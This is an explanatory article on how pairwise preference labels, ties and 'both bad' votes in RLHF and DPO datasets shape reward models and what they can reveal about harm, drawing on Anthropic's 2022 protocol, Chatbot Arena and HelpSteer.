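# Ties, null votes and "neither is good" in preference data, and what they do to measures of harm

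## How a choice between two answers becomes a training signal

Preference data are records of people's choices between answers written by a language model. A labeller, who may be a paid contractor, an expert or an ordinary user, reads a prompt and two answers and says which is better. Developers use these records to train models to be more helpful and less harmful, and to rank finished models against one another. Many datasets name a winner for every pair, either because labellers had no other option or because the developer removed the cases without a winner (ties, votes that both answers are bad, and votes from people unable to compare the two). But if both answers are harmful, the winner is harmful too. How much a large collection of such choices can reveal about harm depends first on the arithmetic that turns them into a training signal.

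The classic way to train a model on choices between answers is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's question. They then collect preference data and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any answer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores.

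### Collecting and storing a comparison

In a pairwise comparison, a labeller compares two answers to the same prompt. The labeller may record the judgment on a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early RLHF work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, so the labeller had to lean towards one answer. Both scales record how strong the preference was as well as which answer was preferred. As Lambert notes, Anthropic nonetheless reduced the eight points to a binary label before training its reward model, and others have done the same.

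Other details are also lost when developers build the dataset. Where labellers rank several answers at once, developers often split the ranking into pairs, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes. Where several labellers judge the same pair, many developers keep only the majority's verdict, so a narrow majority and a unanimous one leave the same record. Absolute ratings can be lost too. The makers of UltraFeedback, a well-known dataset of judgments by AI systems, started with a rating for each answer, then paired the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a randomly picked lower-rated one. The resulting pair has the same form whether the ratings were 5 and 4 or 2 and 1.

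The remaining data is a list of triples, each containing a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Lambert warns against reading "chosen" and "rejected" as verdicts on quality. The chosen answer is often only better than the alternatives shown, not correct in any global sense. Both answers may be wrong, and a model can still learn something from the label. That is a fair defence of the practice if the aim is to learn what makes one answer better than another, but it does not help someone who wants to know whether either answer was good.

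### The Bradley–Terry formula

To learn from the triples, a developer needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. In its original form each contestant has a positive strength, and its chance of beating a rival is its own strength divided by the sum of the two. Reward modelling uses the logarithm of the strength as the score, which gives

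P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here A and B are two answers to the same prompt, r_A and r_B are their scores, exp is the exponential function, and P(A wins) is the probability that a labeller prefers A. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 point raises the leader's chance to 73.1%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88.1%. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, equivalently describes r_A − r_B as the log odds that a labeller prefers A, so a lead of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1.

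*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) treats the formula as a local approximation to a messier process in which labellers get tired, read ambiguous instructions and disagree about values. The formula also allows only two outcomes, a win for A or a win for B, though some extensions give a tie its own probability.

The scores come from a neural network. The developer takes a language model, removes the layer that predicts the next word and puts in its place a small layer that outputs a single number. The network reads the prompt together with one answer and returns that answer's score. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to making the following loss as small as possible on average over the dataset:

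Loss = −log P(chosen wins) = log(1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected)))

The logarithm is natural, and r_chosen and r_rejected are the scores of the stored winner and loser. The loss is 0.693 if the two scores are equal, 0.313 if the chosen answer scores 1 higher, and 1.313 if it scores 1 lower.

The slope of the loss is −(1 − P) with respect to the chosen score and +(1 − P) with respect to the rejected score, where P is the probability that the formula currently gives to the recorded choice. A training step therefore pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down equally hard. The push is 0.269 each way when the chosen score leads by 1, and it shrinks as the lead grows. Nothing in the loss pushes both scores in the same direction. If each answer's score could move independently of all others, the midpoint of the pair would stay where it was when training began.

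### From scores to a language model

Once there is a reward model, the developer has the language model answer many prompts, scores each answer, and trains the language model to favour answers that score well. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the model it started as, usually called the reference model. Without that penalty, the language model tends to collapse onto odd answers that score well because of the reward model's mistakes. Training maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. A larger β penalises drift more strongly.

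For a single prompt x this problem has an exact solution, which Zhao derives:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The left side is the probability that the trained model gives answer y to prompt x, π_ref is that probability under the reference model, r(x,y) is the answer's score, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Developers cannot compute this for every possible answer, so they approach it by repeatedly sampling answers and making small updates to the model. These updates move the model toward probabilities in which each answer's reference probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its score, then rescaled.

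Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same result without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) rearranges the solution above so that an answer's score becomes β × log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β × log Z(x), then substitutes this score into the Bradley–Terry formula. Both answers in a comparison belong to the same prompt, so they share the Z(x) term, which cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The resulting loss depends only on how much more likely each answer has become relative to the reference model. The developer can train the language model directly on the stored triples, and each step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. Because DPO still uses the Bradley–Terry formula, everything that follows from the formula also applies to DPO.

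### The missing zero point

Adding the same constant c to both scores in a pair leaves their difference unchanged, because (r_A + c) − (r_B + c) = r_A − r_B. The probability and the loss therefore stay the same too. Statisticians have long known this about the Bradley–Terry model, which *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) describes as identifiable only up to an additive constant. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) explains that a constraint must be added to get definite scores. A common constraint is that the scores sum to zero.

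The free constant hardly matters in a sports league, because chains of matches connect every team to every other. There is only one constant for the whole league, and once it is fixed, all the scores are comparable. In preference data, labellers compare only answers to the same prompt, so no comparison connects an answer about tax law to one about explosives. Zhao therefore proves the result for a constant c(x) that may differ from prompt to prompt, and concludes that the zero level is arbitrary for each prompt separately.

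Suppose we knew each answer's true score on a scale where zero is the harm threshold. An answer below zero is unacceptably harmful, regardless of the answer it is compared with. In one prompt, a user asks how to store bleach at home. Both answers are accurate, but one is clearer, so it scores 2 and the other scores 1. In another, a user asks how to secretly read a partner's messages. Both answers give a working method, but one adds a warning, so it scores −1 and the other scores −2.

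| Pair | Better answer | Worse answer | Difference | Chance that the better answer wins | Loss if it wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 2 | 1 | 1 | 73.1% | 0.313 |
| Unacceptable | −1 | −2 | 1 | 73.1% | 0.313 |

Adding 3 to both scores in the second row gives the first row. Under this loss, a choice between a good answer and a better one is the same observation as a choice between a harmful answer and a less harmful one.

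More comparisons of the same kind would not distinguish a pool of harmful answers from a pool of good ones. Halpern and colleagues restate a theorem for the ideal case, where comparisons are unlimited and each answer's score can be set independently. In that case, the trained scores rank the answers to a prompt by how often each would beat another answer drawn at random from the same pool of candidates. If every candidate is harmful, the least harmful one ranks first, just as the best one does in a pool of good answers.

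The later training of the language model doesn't repair the gap either. Adding c(x) to every score for a prompt multiplies both Z(x) and each term in the solution above by the same factor, which cancels. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) states the general result, which goes back to the DPO paper, that two reward functions differing only by a function of the prompt lead to the same optimal language model. In the example, training shifts the odds towards the answer with the warning just as strongly as it shifts them towards the clearer advice on bleach.

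Whether the missing zero matters depends on how the scores are used. Picking the best of several answers to one prompt requires only their order, so the missing zero does no damage. If the candidates include a refusal or a safe answer, and labellers have preferred such answers in similar cases, relative scores may be all that training needs. But relative scores can't show whether the best answer is good enough, which matters if a developer wants, for instance, to block every answer below some cutoff. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says that a single reward score has no probabilistic meaning of its own, and that using it for safety gating requires a further calibration step. That step has to draw on something other than the comparisons, such as labels for whether each answer is acceptable.

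Some developers set a zero point for the reward. Before reinforcement learning began, the InstructGPT team shifted its reward model's scores so that answers written by its own labellers averaged 0. This shift adds the same constant for every prompt, although the comparisons leave a separate constant undetermined for each prompt. A score of 0 then means "about as good as a typical human-written demonstration" rather than "just barely acceptable".

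### What trained scores may carry anyway

A real reward model uses a single network to score all prompts and answers, so what it learns from one comparison changes its scores elsewhere, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out. The argument so far has left this out by treating each answer's score as free to move by itself. If a dataset has many mixed pairs in which an answer with instructions for a crime loses to one without, the network may learn to score such instructions lower wherever they appear. It would then give low scores to both answers in an all-harmful pair, even though that pair's own label never required it. The network can learn something about level this way, but the loss does not guarantee it.

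Recent evidence suggests that reward models' raw scores carry some information about the quality of answers across different prompts, at least for helpfulness. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested six released reward models on 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which human annotators rated four answers per prompt from 0 to 4. For each model, the study pooled all the answers and kept the 30% with the highest raw scores, regardless of prompt. The selected answers had a mean human rating of 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the model, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for a selection by the human ratings themselves.

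Part of that gain could come from ranking answers well within each prompt. To check, the two researchers had other language models write extra answers to every prompt, averaged the reward model's scores for these, and subtracted the average from the scores of the original answers. This keeps the order of answers within each prompt but removes much of the difference between prompts. The selection got worse for all six models. For the three trained only on comparisons, the mean rating fell by 0.15 to 0.33 points, so their raw scores must have held useful information about how answers to different prompts compare, even though the Bradley–Terry loss does not train for this.

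The same experiments give good reasons not to rely on it. For five of the six models, a cutoff that kept 30% of the answers in one half of HelpSteer kept between 46% and 60% in HelpSteer2, a related dataset. In HelpSteer2, differences between prompts also account for 34% to 64% of the variation in the models' scores, but practically none of the variation in the human ratings. Much of what looks like an answer's level of quality in a raw score is therefore probably something else about the prompt. The usual test of a reward model, which checks how well it orders answers to the same prompt, would not reveal the problem. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models, the version that learned only from differences within a prompt did best on this test (76.1% of pairs correct, against 75.3% for a version that also learned each prompt's average rating), but it selected worse answers across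 prompts.

The absolute quality of the answers in a pair can affect training even where the loss ignores it, because the answers are also text that the model learns to write. *AIR* (2025) compared DPO training on pairs with similar gaps in quality but different absolute scores, such as 9 against 7 and 3 against 1. Models trained on pairs whose chosen answer scored 8 or more did better by 9.35 points overall than models trained on pairs whose chosen answer scored 6 or less. *AIR* suggests that two competent answers give a clearer signal, while poor pairs add noise.

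These results concern helpfulness and general ability. Raw scores may carry less information about harm, because that information depends on mixed pairs, in which an acceptable answer beats an unacceptable one. A prompt that tends to draw harmful answers from a model will supply few such pairs.

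## What it can mean when a labeller names no winner

A labeller who finds both answers harmful may decline to name a winner. Labellers also decline when both answers are equally good, when each is better in its own way, or when they don't understand what they are reading. Any label with no winner is a null vote. If a dataset records all null votes the same way, nobody can later tell the reason for each one.

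### Five states and two questions

Suppose again that each answer has a true score, with zero at the harm threshold. "Good" here means only that an answer scores zero or more, and "bad" that it scores less. A labeller who hesitates between two answers may be in any of five states:

- Equal and good. A user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, and both replies give the same correct warning in different words.
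- Equal and bad. A user asks for a joke about a colleague's accent, and both replies mock the accent with about the same cruelty.
- Both bad, but one worse. A user asks how they look in a photo. One reply calls them ugly, and the other adds that nobody will ever love them. The labeller can rank the two insults and still reject both.
- Not comparable. A user asks how to come off a sedative. One reply is a curt refusal. The other is a helpful explanation with one risky line about doses. The refusal is safer and the explanation is more useful, and the labeller has no way to trade one against the other.
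- Unable to judge. Two replies disagree about whether two medicines are safe together, and the labeller knows no pharmacology. One reply may be far more dangerous, but the labeller can't tell which.

Two questions sort these states. How far apart are the answers, and is at least one of them acceptable? The answers' distance from each other is the gap, and their position relative to the harm threshold is the level. In symbols:

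Tie: |r_A − r_B| < δ

Both bad: max(r_A, r_B) < 0

Here r_A and r_B are the true scores, δ is the smallest gap the labeller would bother to report, and max picks the higher score. If δ = 0.5, scores of 2 and 2 are a tie between good answers, scores of −1 and −4 are a both-bad pair without a tie, and scores of −1 and −1 are both a tie and a both-bad pair. The two conditions are independent, because adding a constant to both scores can change whether both answers are bad but not whether they tie. Answers scoring 0.1 and −0.1 also tie, but only one is acceptable, so none of the five names fits this borderline pair.

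In the last two states the labeller can't tell how the two responses compare, but it may still be obvious how good or bad they are. For example, someone who has no idea which of two bomb recipes would work can see that neither is acceptable.

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark for training agents from comparisons of short clips of their behaviour. Its labellers are simulated, and the program that simulates them applies much the same two conditions. The program adds up the reward in each clip and discards the pair if even the better clip falls below a "skip threshold". It then checks whether the two clips in each remaining pair are close enough in reward to count as a tie. With a skip threshold of zero, it would discard both a pair scoring −1 and −4 and a pair scoring −1 and −1, so the data would not show that only the first pair had a better clip. Lee and colleagues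 call the discarded pairs "incomparable", although the program has the exact reward of both clips and could compare them.

### What each set of buttons can record

A human labeller who can click only once faces the same problem. The table lists what a labeller in each state might press when the interface offers a forced choice between A and B, a three-way choice that adds a tie, or a four-way choice that also adds "both bad".

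| State | Forced choice | Three-way choice | Four-way choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal and good | A or B, arbitrarily | Tie | Tie |
| Equal and bad | A or B, arbitrarily | Tie | Tie or both bad |
| Both bad, one worse | The less harmful answer | The less harmful answer | The less harmful answer or both bad |
| Not comparable | A or B | A, B or tie | A, B or tie; both bad if neither is acceptable |
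| Unable to judge | A guess | A guess or tie | A guess, tie or both bad |

A forced choice records all five states as wins. A three-way choice separates out ties but doesn't distinguish two good answers from two bad ones. A four-way choice adds a "both bad" option, but when a labeller thinks one insult is much worse than the other, a vote for the milder one hides that it was unacceptable, and a "both bad" vote hides that it was milder. A tie doesn't reliably mean that both answers were acceptable either, because a labeller who sees two equally bad answers could choose "tie" or "both bad" unless the instructions say which takes priority. Asking separately how much the answers differ and how good each one is would avoid the conflict.

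A developer of Judge Arena, a public voting site, defended the three-way choice in a discussion thread called *Add "both bad" option*, arguing that A, B and tie are mutually exclusive and together cover every case. The three options do cover every possible gap in quality between two answers, provided the voter can compare them at all. But they don't record the level of quality, which "both bad" would. A user in the thread raised this problem in practical terms, asking how the results could reflect tasks that are hard for both models.

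The best-known four-way interface is Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote on the answers. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) write in *Chatbot Arena* that the site offers "tie" and "both are bad" to voters who are unsure, so either button could also collect votes from people who are unable to judge. LMArena, the company that grew out of the site, instead tells people that they need not vote if they are unsure which answer is better. Voters who take this advice leave no record. The company also describes "both are bad" as meaning that neither answer meets the voter's own standards, so the threshold can differ between voters.

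People also differ in their tolerance for ties. *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021) measured agreement among crowd workers who could choose A, B or a tie, using Fleiss' kappa, on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.247 when ties counted as wins for A and 0.266 when they counted as wins for B. It fell to 0.073 when the researchers compared only "tie" with "not a tie", so the workers barely agreed on what counted as a tie. In aggregate, ties still carry some information about the gap, since *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found them more common on Chatbot Arena when the two models were closely matched.

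Different wording or more buttons can help, but only if each button has a single meaning. The annotators for *Aya Model* (2024), a project to build a multilingual language model, had separate buttons for "Both good", "Both bad" and "Incomprehensible prompt". Their instructions were to press "Both good" if the two answers followed the guidelines to a similar degree, and "Both bad" if neither could fulfil the task or follow the rules. Read literally, both definitions fit two equally poor answers, because "Both good" requires only that the answers be similar. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) made the opposite choice to Judge Arena. It gave labellers six strengths of preference and "Neither response is valid", but no tie, so someone who found two answers equally good had to lean one way.

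### "Tie" and "can't tell" in 2017

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought learning from human comparisons to modern neural networks, training agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the clip in which better things happened. They could also press "tie" if the clips looked about the same, or "can't tell" if they didn't understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate. In the Atari instructions, "can't tell" was meant only for real confusion.

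The two buttons had different effects on training. For each usable judgment, the database held the two clips and a pair of weights. A win put all the weight on the preferred clip, and a tie put half on each. The researchers left every "can't tell" pair out of the database. With P as the Bradley–Terry probability that A wins, the loss for a tie is

Loss = −½ log P − ½ log(1 − P)

The loss on a tie is lowest, at 0.693, when the two clips' scores are equal, and rises to 0.813 when one score is higher by 1. At that difference, the loss has a gradient of magnitude 0.231 for each score, and a training step pushes the higher score down and the lower score up. A tie therefore pulls the scores together without moving their midpoint. Christiano and colleagues remark in a footnote about their simulated labeller that ties give the reward model significant information as long as they aren't too common.

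One of the robot tasks was to keep a pendulum pointing up. Contractors were told to expect many ties in which the pendulum had fallen, and many "can't tells" in which it was off the side of the screen. In the paper's main text, a tie means that two clips are "equally good". Two clips of fallen pendulums are equally bad, but a tie between them produces the same label and the same loss as a tie between two good clips.

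A tie doesn't show whether both options are good or both are bad. This did little harm in 2017, because the clips could start from different situations. Labellers could compare a fallen pendulum with an upright one, and such comparisons would lower the fallen one's score relative to the rest. Language-model comparisons don't link different prompts in this way. If every answer to a prompt is harmful, a tie between two of them doesn't show how they compare with an acceptable one.

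Mathematical models of preference have often not distinguished a tie from a missing preference. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026), written in 2022, lists nine methods for tuning a system to one person's feedback. Only one could represent indifference between options, and none could represent the absence of a preference. The interfaces that Ou and colleagues tested have an "I don't know" option and an "I'm satisfied" option. Users choose the second to say that a result is good enough, which they can't do when the only choices are A, B and tie.

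### Telling "equal" from "not comparable"

A labeller who finds two answers equal and one who can't weigh them against each other may both press "tie". Philosophers have a test for telling these cases apart, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls the small improvement argument. The entry illustrates it with Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist.

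In the sedative example, the labeller ranks neither the curt refusal nor the risky explanation above the other. Adding advice to call a doctor would make the refusal slightly better. If the original refusal and the explanation were exactly equal, the improved refusal would also be better than the explanation. So if the labeller still can't choose between the improved refusal and the explanation, the original two responses weren't equal.

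The improvement has to be bigger than the argument suggests, because real labellers call small gaps ties. The old refusal might trail the explanation by almost δ, the smallest gap the labeller would report. The new refusal would then have to be about 2δ better than the old one to lead by a reportable gap. A tie that survives a barely noticeable improvement therefore doesn't show that the answers are incomparable.

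Philosophers also dispute what the test proves. One answer may be better without the labeller knowing which, or "better" may be too vague to settle the case. Ruth Chang argues that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Training doesn't require settling this dispute, because "equal" is a wrong or at least unsupported label on any of these accounts. Storing the pair as a tie pulls the two scores together. Once they match, any improvement to the refusal that raises its score makes it the predicted favourite over the explanation.

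The encyclopedia entry adds that comparisons usually concern some particular consideration. The refusal is better on harm and the explanation is better on usefulness, so the difficulty comes from asking which is better overall. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, likewise objects that a reward model compresses helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone and much else into one number. Asking about harm separately would make many incomparable pairs comparable, but not all, since an insult and a leaked home address are both harms and may be just as hard to weigh against each other.

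### A refusal against nonsense

Suppose a user asks how to make a nerve agent, and one answer is a polite refusal while the other is a string of unconnected words. Neither would help anyone make a weapon, so both answers are equally good on harm. The refusal is clearly better on overall quality. A labeller who judges answers by whether they complete the user's task might see two failures and press "both bad", and the *Aya Model* instructions could support that reading.

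A vote that both answers are bad can mean that both are harmful or that both are useless. A count of such votes measures harm only if the instructions define "bad" as harmful. Wang and colleagues filtered out potentially unsafe prompts and answers before labelling began, so nearly all the votes for "Neither response is valid" in their data are probably about quality.

### Why disagreement is not a tie

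Suppose 100 people compare the refusal with the explanation about sedatives. Fifty firmly prefer the refusal because they find the risky line unacceptable, and the other fifty firmly prefer the explanation because they think the line is harmless in context. The average preference is zero even though every person sees a large gap. This differs from a tie, which is one person's judgment that the gap is small.

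The loss used in 2017 can't distinguish one vote for each side from two ties, because both add −log P − log(1 − P) to the loss. Both pull the scores together. Equal scores correctly predict that a randomly chosen person is equally likely to pick either answer, but they don't show that half the group put the explanation below the harm threshold, which a developer worried about harm would want to know.

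Such splits are common. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair. It counted a pair as divided if people disagreed on the winner, leaving out pairs on which everyone voted for a tie or had only a slight preference. Divided pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and recorded one or more causes of disagreement for each. In the MultiPref sample, safety was a cause in 16% of pairs and a choice between two kinds of refusal in 20%. For instance, people disagreed over two replies to a question about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one rejecting the idea and the other listing methods.

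Standard reward models don't treat pairs that divide labellers as ties either. In one test on HelpSteer2, a model trained on combined ratings scored the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when people agreed on a winner, 0.86 when most called a tie, and 1.22 when they were divided. For divided pairs with strong preferences on both sides, the average was 1.34. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a good reward model would give divided answers equal scores, or at least closer ones. That is reasonable if the aim is to stop a model from learning one side's taste, but equal scores alone would make a divided pair look like a true tie. Their method gives each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single number, so it can also represent how much people differ. It separated divided pairs from agreed ones better than standard reward models did, improving AUROC by 0.16 (0.5 is chance and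 1 is perfect separation).

Dataset builders can also create ties by averaging votes that disagree. For each pair in HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues kept the three votes that agreed most, dropped the pair if those votes were still far apart, and rounded their average to a whole number. Labellers had no tie button, so an average could round to zero only if there were votes on both sides, and pairs with anything stronger than slight preferences on each side were dropped. Every pair stored as "A = B" is therefore a two-to-one split. The researchers released these pairs with the rest of the data but did not train their reward models on them.

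## Why many protocols leave out the "neither" option

Designers of labelling pages may leave out a "neither" button for several reasons. The standard loss can't use a vote that both answers are bad, yet that vote costs as much to collect as any other. Labellers might also press the button to avoid hard judgments. A live chat needs an answer to continue from, and a model may still learn something from a choice between two bad answers. Developers have stated some of these reasons, but much of this explanation is inference from how they built their systems.

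### Anthropic's 2022 protocol

Anthropic's early work on a helpful and harmless assistant is a good test of these reasons because the company published its method and parts of its instructions. The protocol is old, but researchers were still auditing its data two years later, in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024).

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues had crowd workers chat with a model. At each of the model's turns, the workers saw two possible replies and chose one "with which to proceed". In the helpfulness task, workers asked for help with anything text-based and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the red-teaming task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers then reversed the red-team choices for training, so that the less harmful reply counted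 as the winner.

Workers also rated the strength of their preference on the eight-point scale, which had no midpoint. An expanded page of instructions told them to press a button towards the middle, marked with a small A or a small B, when two replies were equally helpful or unhelpful, "especially" if both had serious problems. The stated reason was that this would "help us to avoid teaching the AI any sort of bad behavior".

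Bai and colleagues dropped comparisons in which the worker chose the weakest available preference, and they counted every other comparison as a win, regardless of the preference's strength. The two innermost buttons therefore worked as null votes. If both replies cited invented websites, for example, a worker could drop the pair from the dataset by pressing the small A, but pressing the next button out would record a win for A.

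This rule kept the reward model from learning to favour one serious failure over another, but it also discarded the judgment that both replies had failed. Keeping the pairs would not have preserved that judgment, because raters used the same two buttons for two excellent replies, two terrible ones and a slight preference between any two.

It is unclear whether red-teamers got the same advice. Bai and colleagues describe the expanded page as part of the helpfulness task, while the red-team instructions begin with a request to make the assistant "behave badly". The strength filter applied to both tasks, so a red-teamer who pressed an innermost button also removed the pair. But a red-teamer who found one harmful reply much worse than the other had good reason to press a stronger button, which kept the pair in. After filtering, the datasets held about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000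 red-team comparisons.

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues showed red-teamers two replies because a model's output varies between samples, so a second reply gave them twice as many chances to catch harmful behaviour in each attempt. This also produced pairs for training a reward model to score harmlessness. The researchers left "harmful" undefined because they considered harm complex and subjective, and let each red-teamer decide what it meant when choosing between the replies.

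Leaving harm undefined makes it harder to offer a "neither" option. People can often say which of two replies is more harmful without deciding where harm begins, but they need some threshold to say that both are unacceptable. Ganguli and colleagues did collect one judgment of this kind, asking red-teamers at the end of each conversation to rate from 0 to 4 how well they had succeeded in making the assistant say something bad. The red-teamers reported success about 35% of the time. In many of the other conversations, both replies were presumably harmless at every turn, but the red-teamer still had to choose the more harmful one.

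People also disagreed about what counted as success. When three reviewers rated 1,000 of these conversations, Fleiss' kappa among the reviewers and the original red-teamer was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. Ganguli and colleagues also asked red-teamers to rate how harmful the replies were, but saw no clear signal and left those ratings out of their results. This is a fair reason to distrust absolute judgments of harm, at least when harm isn't defined. But comparisons were not very consistent either. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and the crowd workers agreed on only about 63% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

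### A loss that needs a winner

Bai and colleagues say that they treated all comparisons as binary and so included no ties. The Bradley–Terry loss may be the reason, though they don't say so, because it takes one chosen and one rejected answer. That is a weak reason to exclude ties, since the Atari and robot experiments of 2017 had already trained on them. A both-bad vote is harder to use because it gives this loss no difference between the answers to learn from. A developer who collected such votes and changed nothing else would have to set them aside.

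Developers can leave both-bad votes out of training and still collect them. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave language models moral dilemmas and let them answer "Equal" or "Depends" instead of picking one of two actions. It ranked the models' priorities using only the decisive answers, but reported the rate of neutral answers separately. A developer could likewise report the rate of both-bad votes without changing the training loss.

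Developers can also lose information about how good the answers are when they already have it, as UltraFeedback did when it turned its ratings into pairs. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses a large language model instead of a human labeller to score each answer from 1 to 5 on four qualities, but its dataset also stores only a winner and a loser. No reluctant labeller is involved, and finding out that both answers are poor would take no extra work, but the format has no place to record it.

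### The price of a null vote

Ganguli and colleagues paid workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations. At four turns per conversation, that is roughly 40 cents a comparison. If a share f of votes name no winner and the developer discards them, the cost of each usable comparison rises from c to

c / (1 − f)

If each comparison costs 40 cents, a null rate of 25% raises the cost per usable comparison to 53 cents, and a null rate of 50% raises it to 80 cents. This expense may be why many protocols leave out "neither", but that is a guess. Anthropic was evidently willing to bear some of it, since it paid for comparisons at the weakest preference strength and then discarded them.

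Market researchers have the same problem when they ask people which of several products they would buy. Brazell, Diener and colleagues (2006), in *The no-choice option and dual response choice designs*, say that a no-choice option makes the experiment more like real shopping and more efficient. But someone who chooses that option doesn't reveal which product they find more attractive. One solution they discuss is to have respondents choose among the products first, then choose again with "none" available.

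To measure harm, labellers would first choose the less harmful answer, then judge whether it is acceptable. If it is unacceptable, so is the other one. This works only if the first question is about harm, because the more useful answer may be harmful while the other is a safe refusal.

Labellers spend most of their time writing prompts and reading answers, so a second click to record that neither answer is good should add little time. The cost of labelling is therefore a good reason not to let "neither" replace the comparison, but a poor reason to leave out the "neither" question altogether.

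### Would labellers hide behind the button?

Consumer research gives some support to the worry that labellers would use "neither" to avoid hard choices. *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option* (Dhar, 1997) reports seven studies testing whether people put off choosing when no option has a decisive advantage. In Dhar's account, people often start without a clear ranking and form a preference only because they have to choose. Forcing a labeller to pick may therefore create a preference the labeller didn't already have.

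A labeller who declines to choose between two close answers isn't necessarily avoiding work, because a tie is meant to record a small gap. The risk is greater for both-bad votes, because if "neither" is the only way to avoid naming a winner, some people may press it when two acceptable answers are merely close. Dhar also argues that changing the task can affect how often people defer a choice between the same options, so the share of "neither" votes may depend on the page's design as well as on the answers.

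There is less evidence that people press such buttons out of laziness. The consultancy Human Factors International describes a web-survey experiment by Couper and colleagues in which some respondents saw all the options at once and others had to scroll to reach "None of the above" at the end of the list. If respondents were choosing that option to save effort, they should have picked it more often when they didn't have to scroll. They did not, though they tended to pick options near the top.

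Labellers paid by the task have more reason to hurry than most survey respondents. Ganguli and colleagues saw some red-teamers reuse one template for many attacks, and they point out that the pay scheme rewarded this. But removing the "neither" option doesn't make a hurried worker careful. The worker can still press A every time, and each press is recorded as a win. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, cite a similar warning from survey methodology that forced-choice formats "may substitute one type of response effect for another".

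Weak preferences are also less stable than strong ones. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how language models should use what they remember about a user, had ten people repeat their judgments after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again in 73.9% of the pairs where they had first called it "much better", but in only 58.6% of those where they had called it "slightly better". Ten people judging personalisation can't settle how stable judgments of harm are. Still, the result gives developers little reason to expect much from the extra wins they get by forcing people to choose between near-equal answers.

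Parker and Schrift (2011) argue in *Rejectable Choice Sets* that a no-choice option affects people's choices even when nobody selects it. If this holds for labelling, adding a "neither" button would change some of the votes for A and B, and a developer couldn't safely merge old and new data. Asking labellers to compare A and B before asking whether either is good might reduce the effect, although they would soon learn to expect the second question.

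### Keeping the conversation going

In Anthropic's interface, the chat continued from whichever reply the worker chose, so a "neither" button alone would have left the worker with nothing to respond to. This was probably a reason to leave it out. But pressing the small A or small B already gave the chat a reply to continue from while keeping the pair out of the training data. A checkbox for "neither is acceptable" could have worked the same way and also recorded that the worker found both replies unacceptable.

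During the final phase of collection, Anthropic also let workers hired through the freelancing site Upwork edit one of the replies. The dataset then recorded the edited reply as better than the original, instead of comparing the model's two replies. If a worker turned a bad reply into a good one, the pair contained one good reply and one bad one, which can teach a reward model something about absolute quality. The edits affected less than 10% of the data from that phase, and only data about helpfulness.

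For red-teaming, continuing the chat probably made the problem worse. Each conversation continued from the more harmful of the two replies, which Bai and colleagues said allowed workers to "fully trick and exploit models". This should make it more likely that both of the next replies are harmful too. They believed that this design made it difficult to train models that were both helpful and harmless. They recommended that other developers of harmless chat models have people mostly choose replies that move the conversation in a better direction.

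### Learning from two bad answers

A both-bad vote that replaces the comparison can discard a clear preference, as with the two insults about a user's photo. If their true scores are −1 and −4, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the milder one a 95% chance of winning, and a model that learns this preference should do less damage when it fails. If the scores are −1 and −1.2, the chance is only 55%, so a single label is little better than a coin toss. The argument for forcing a choice is therefore much stronger when the bad answers differ clearly than when they barely differ.

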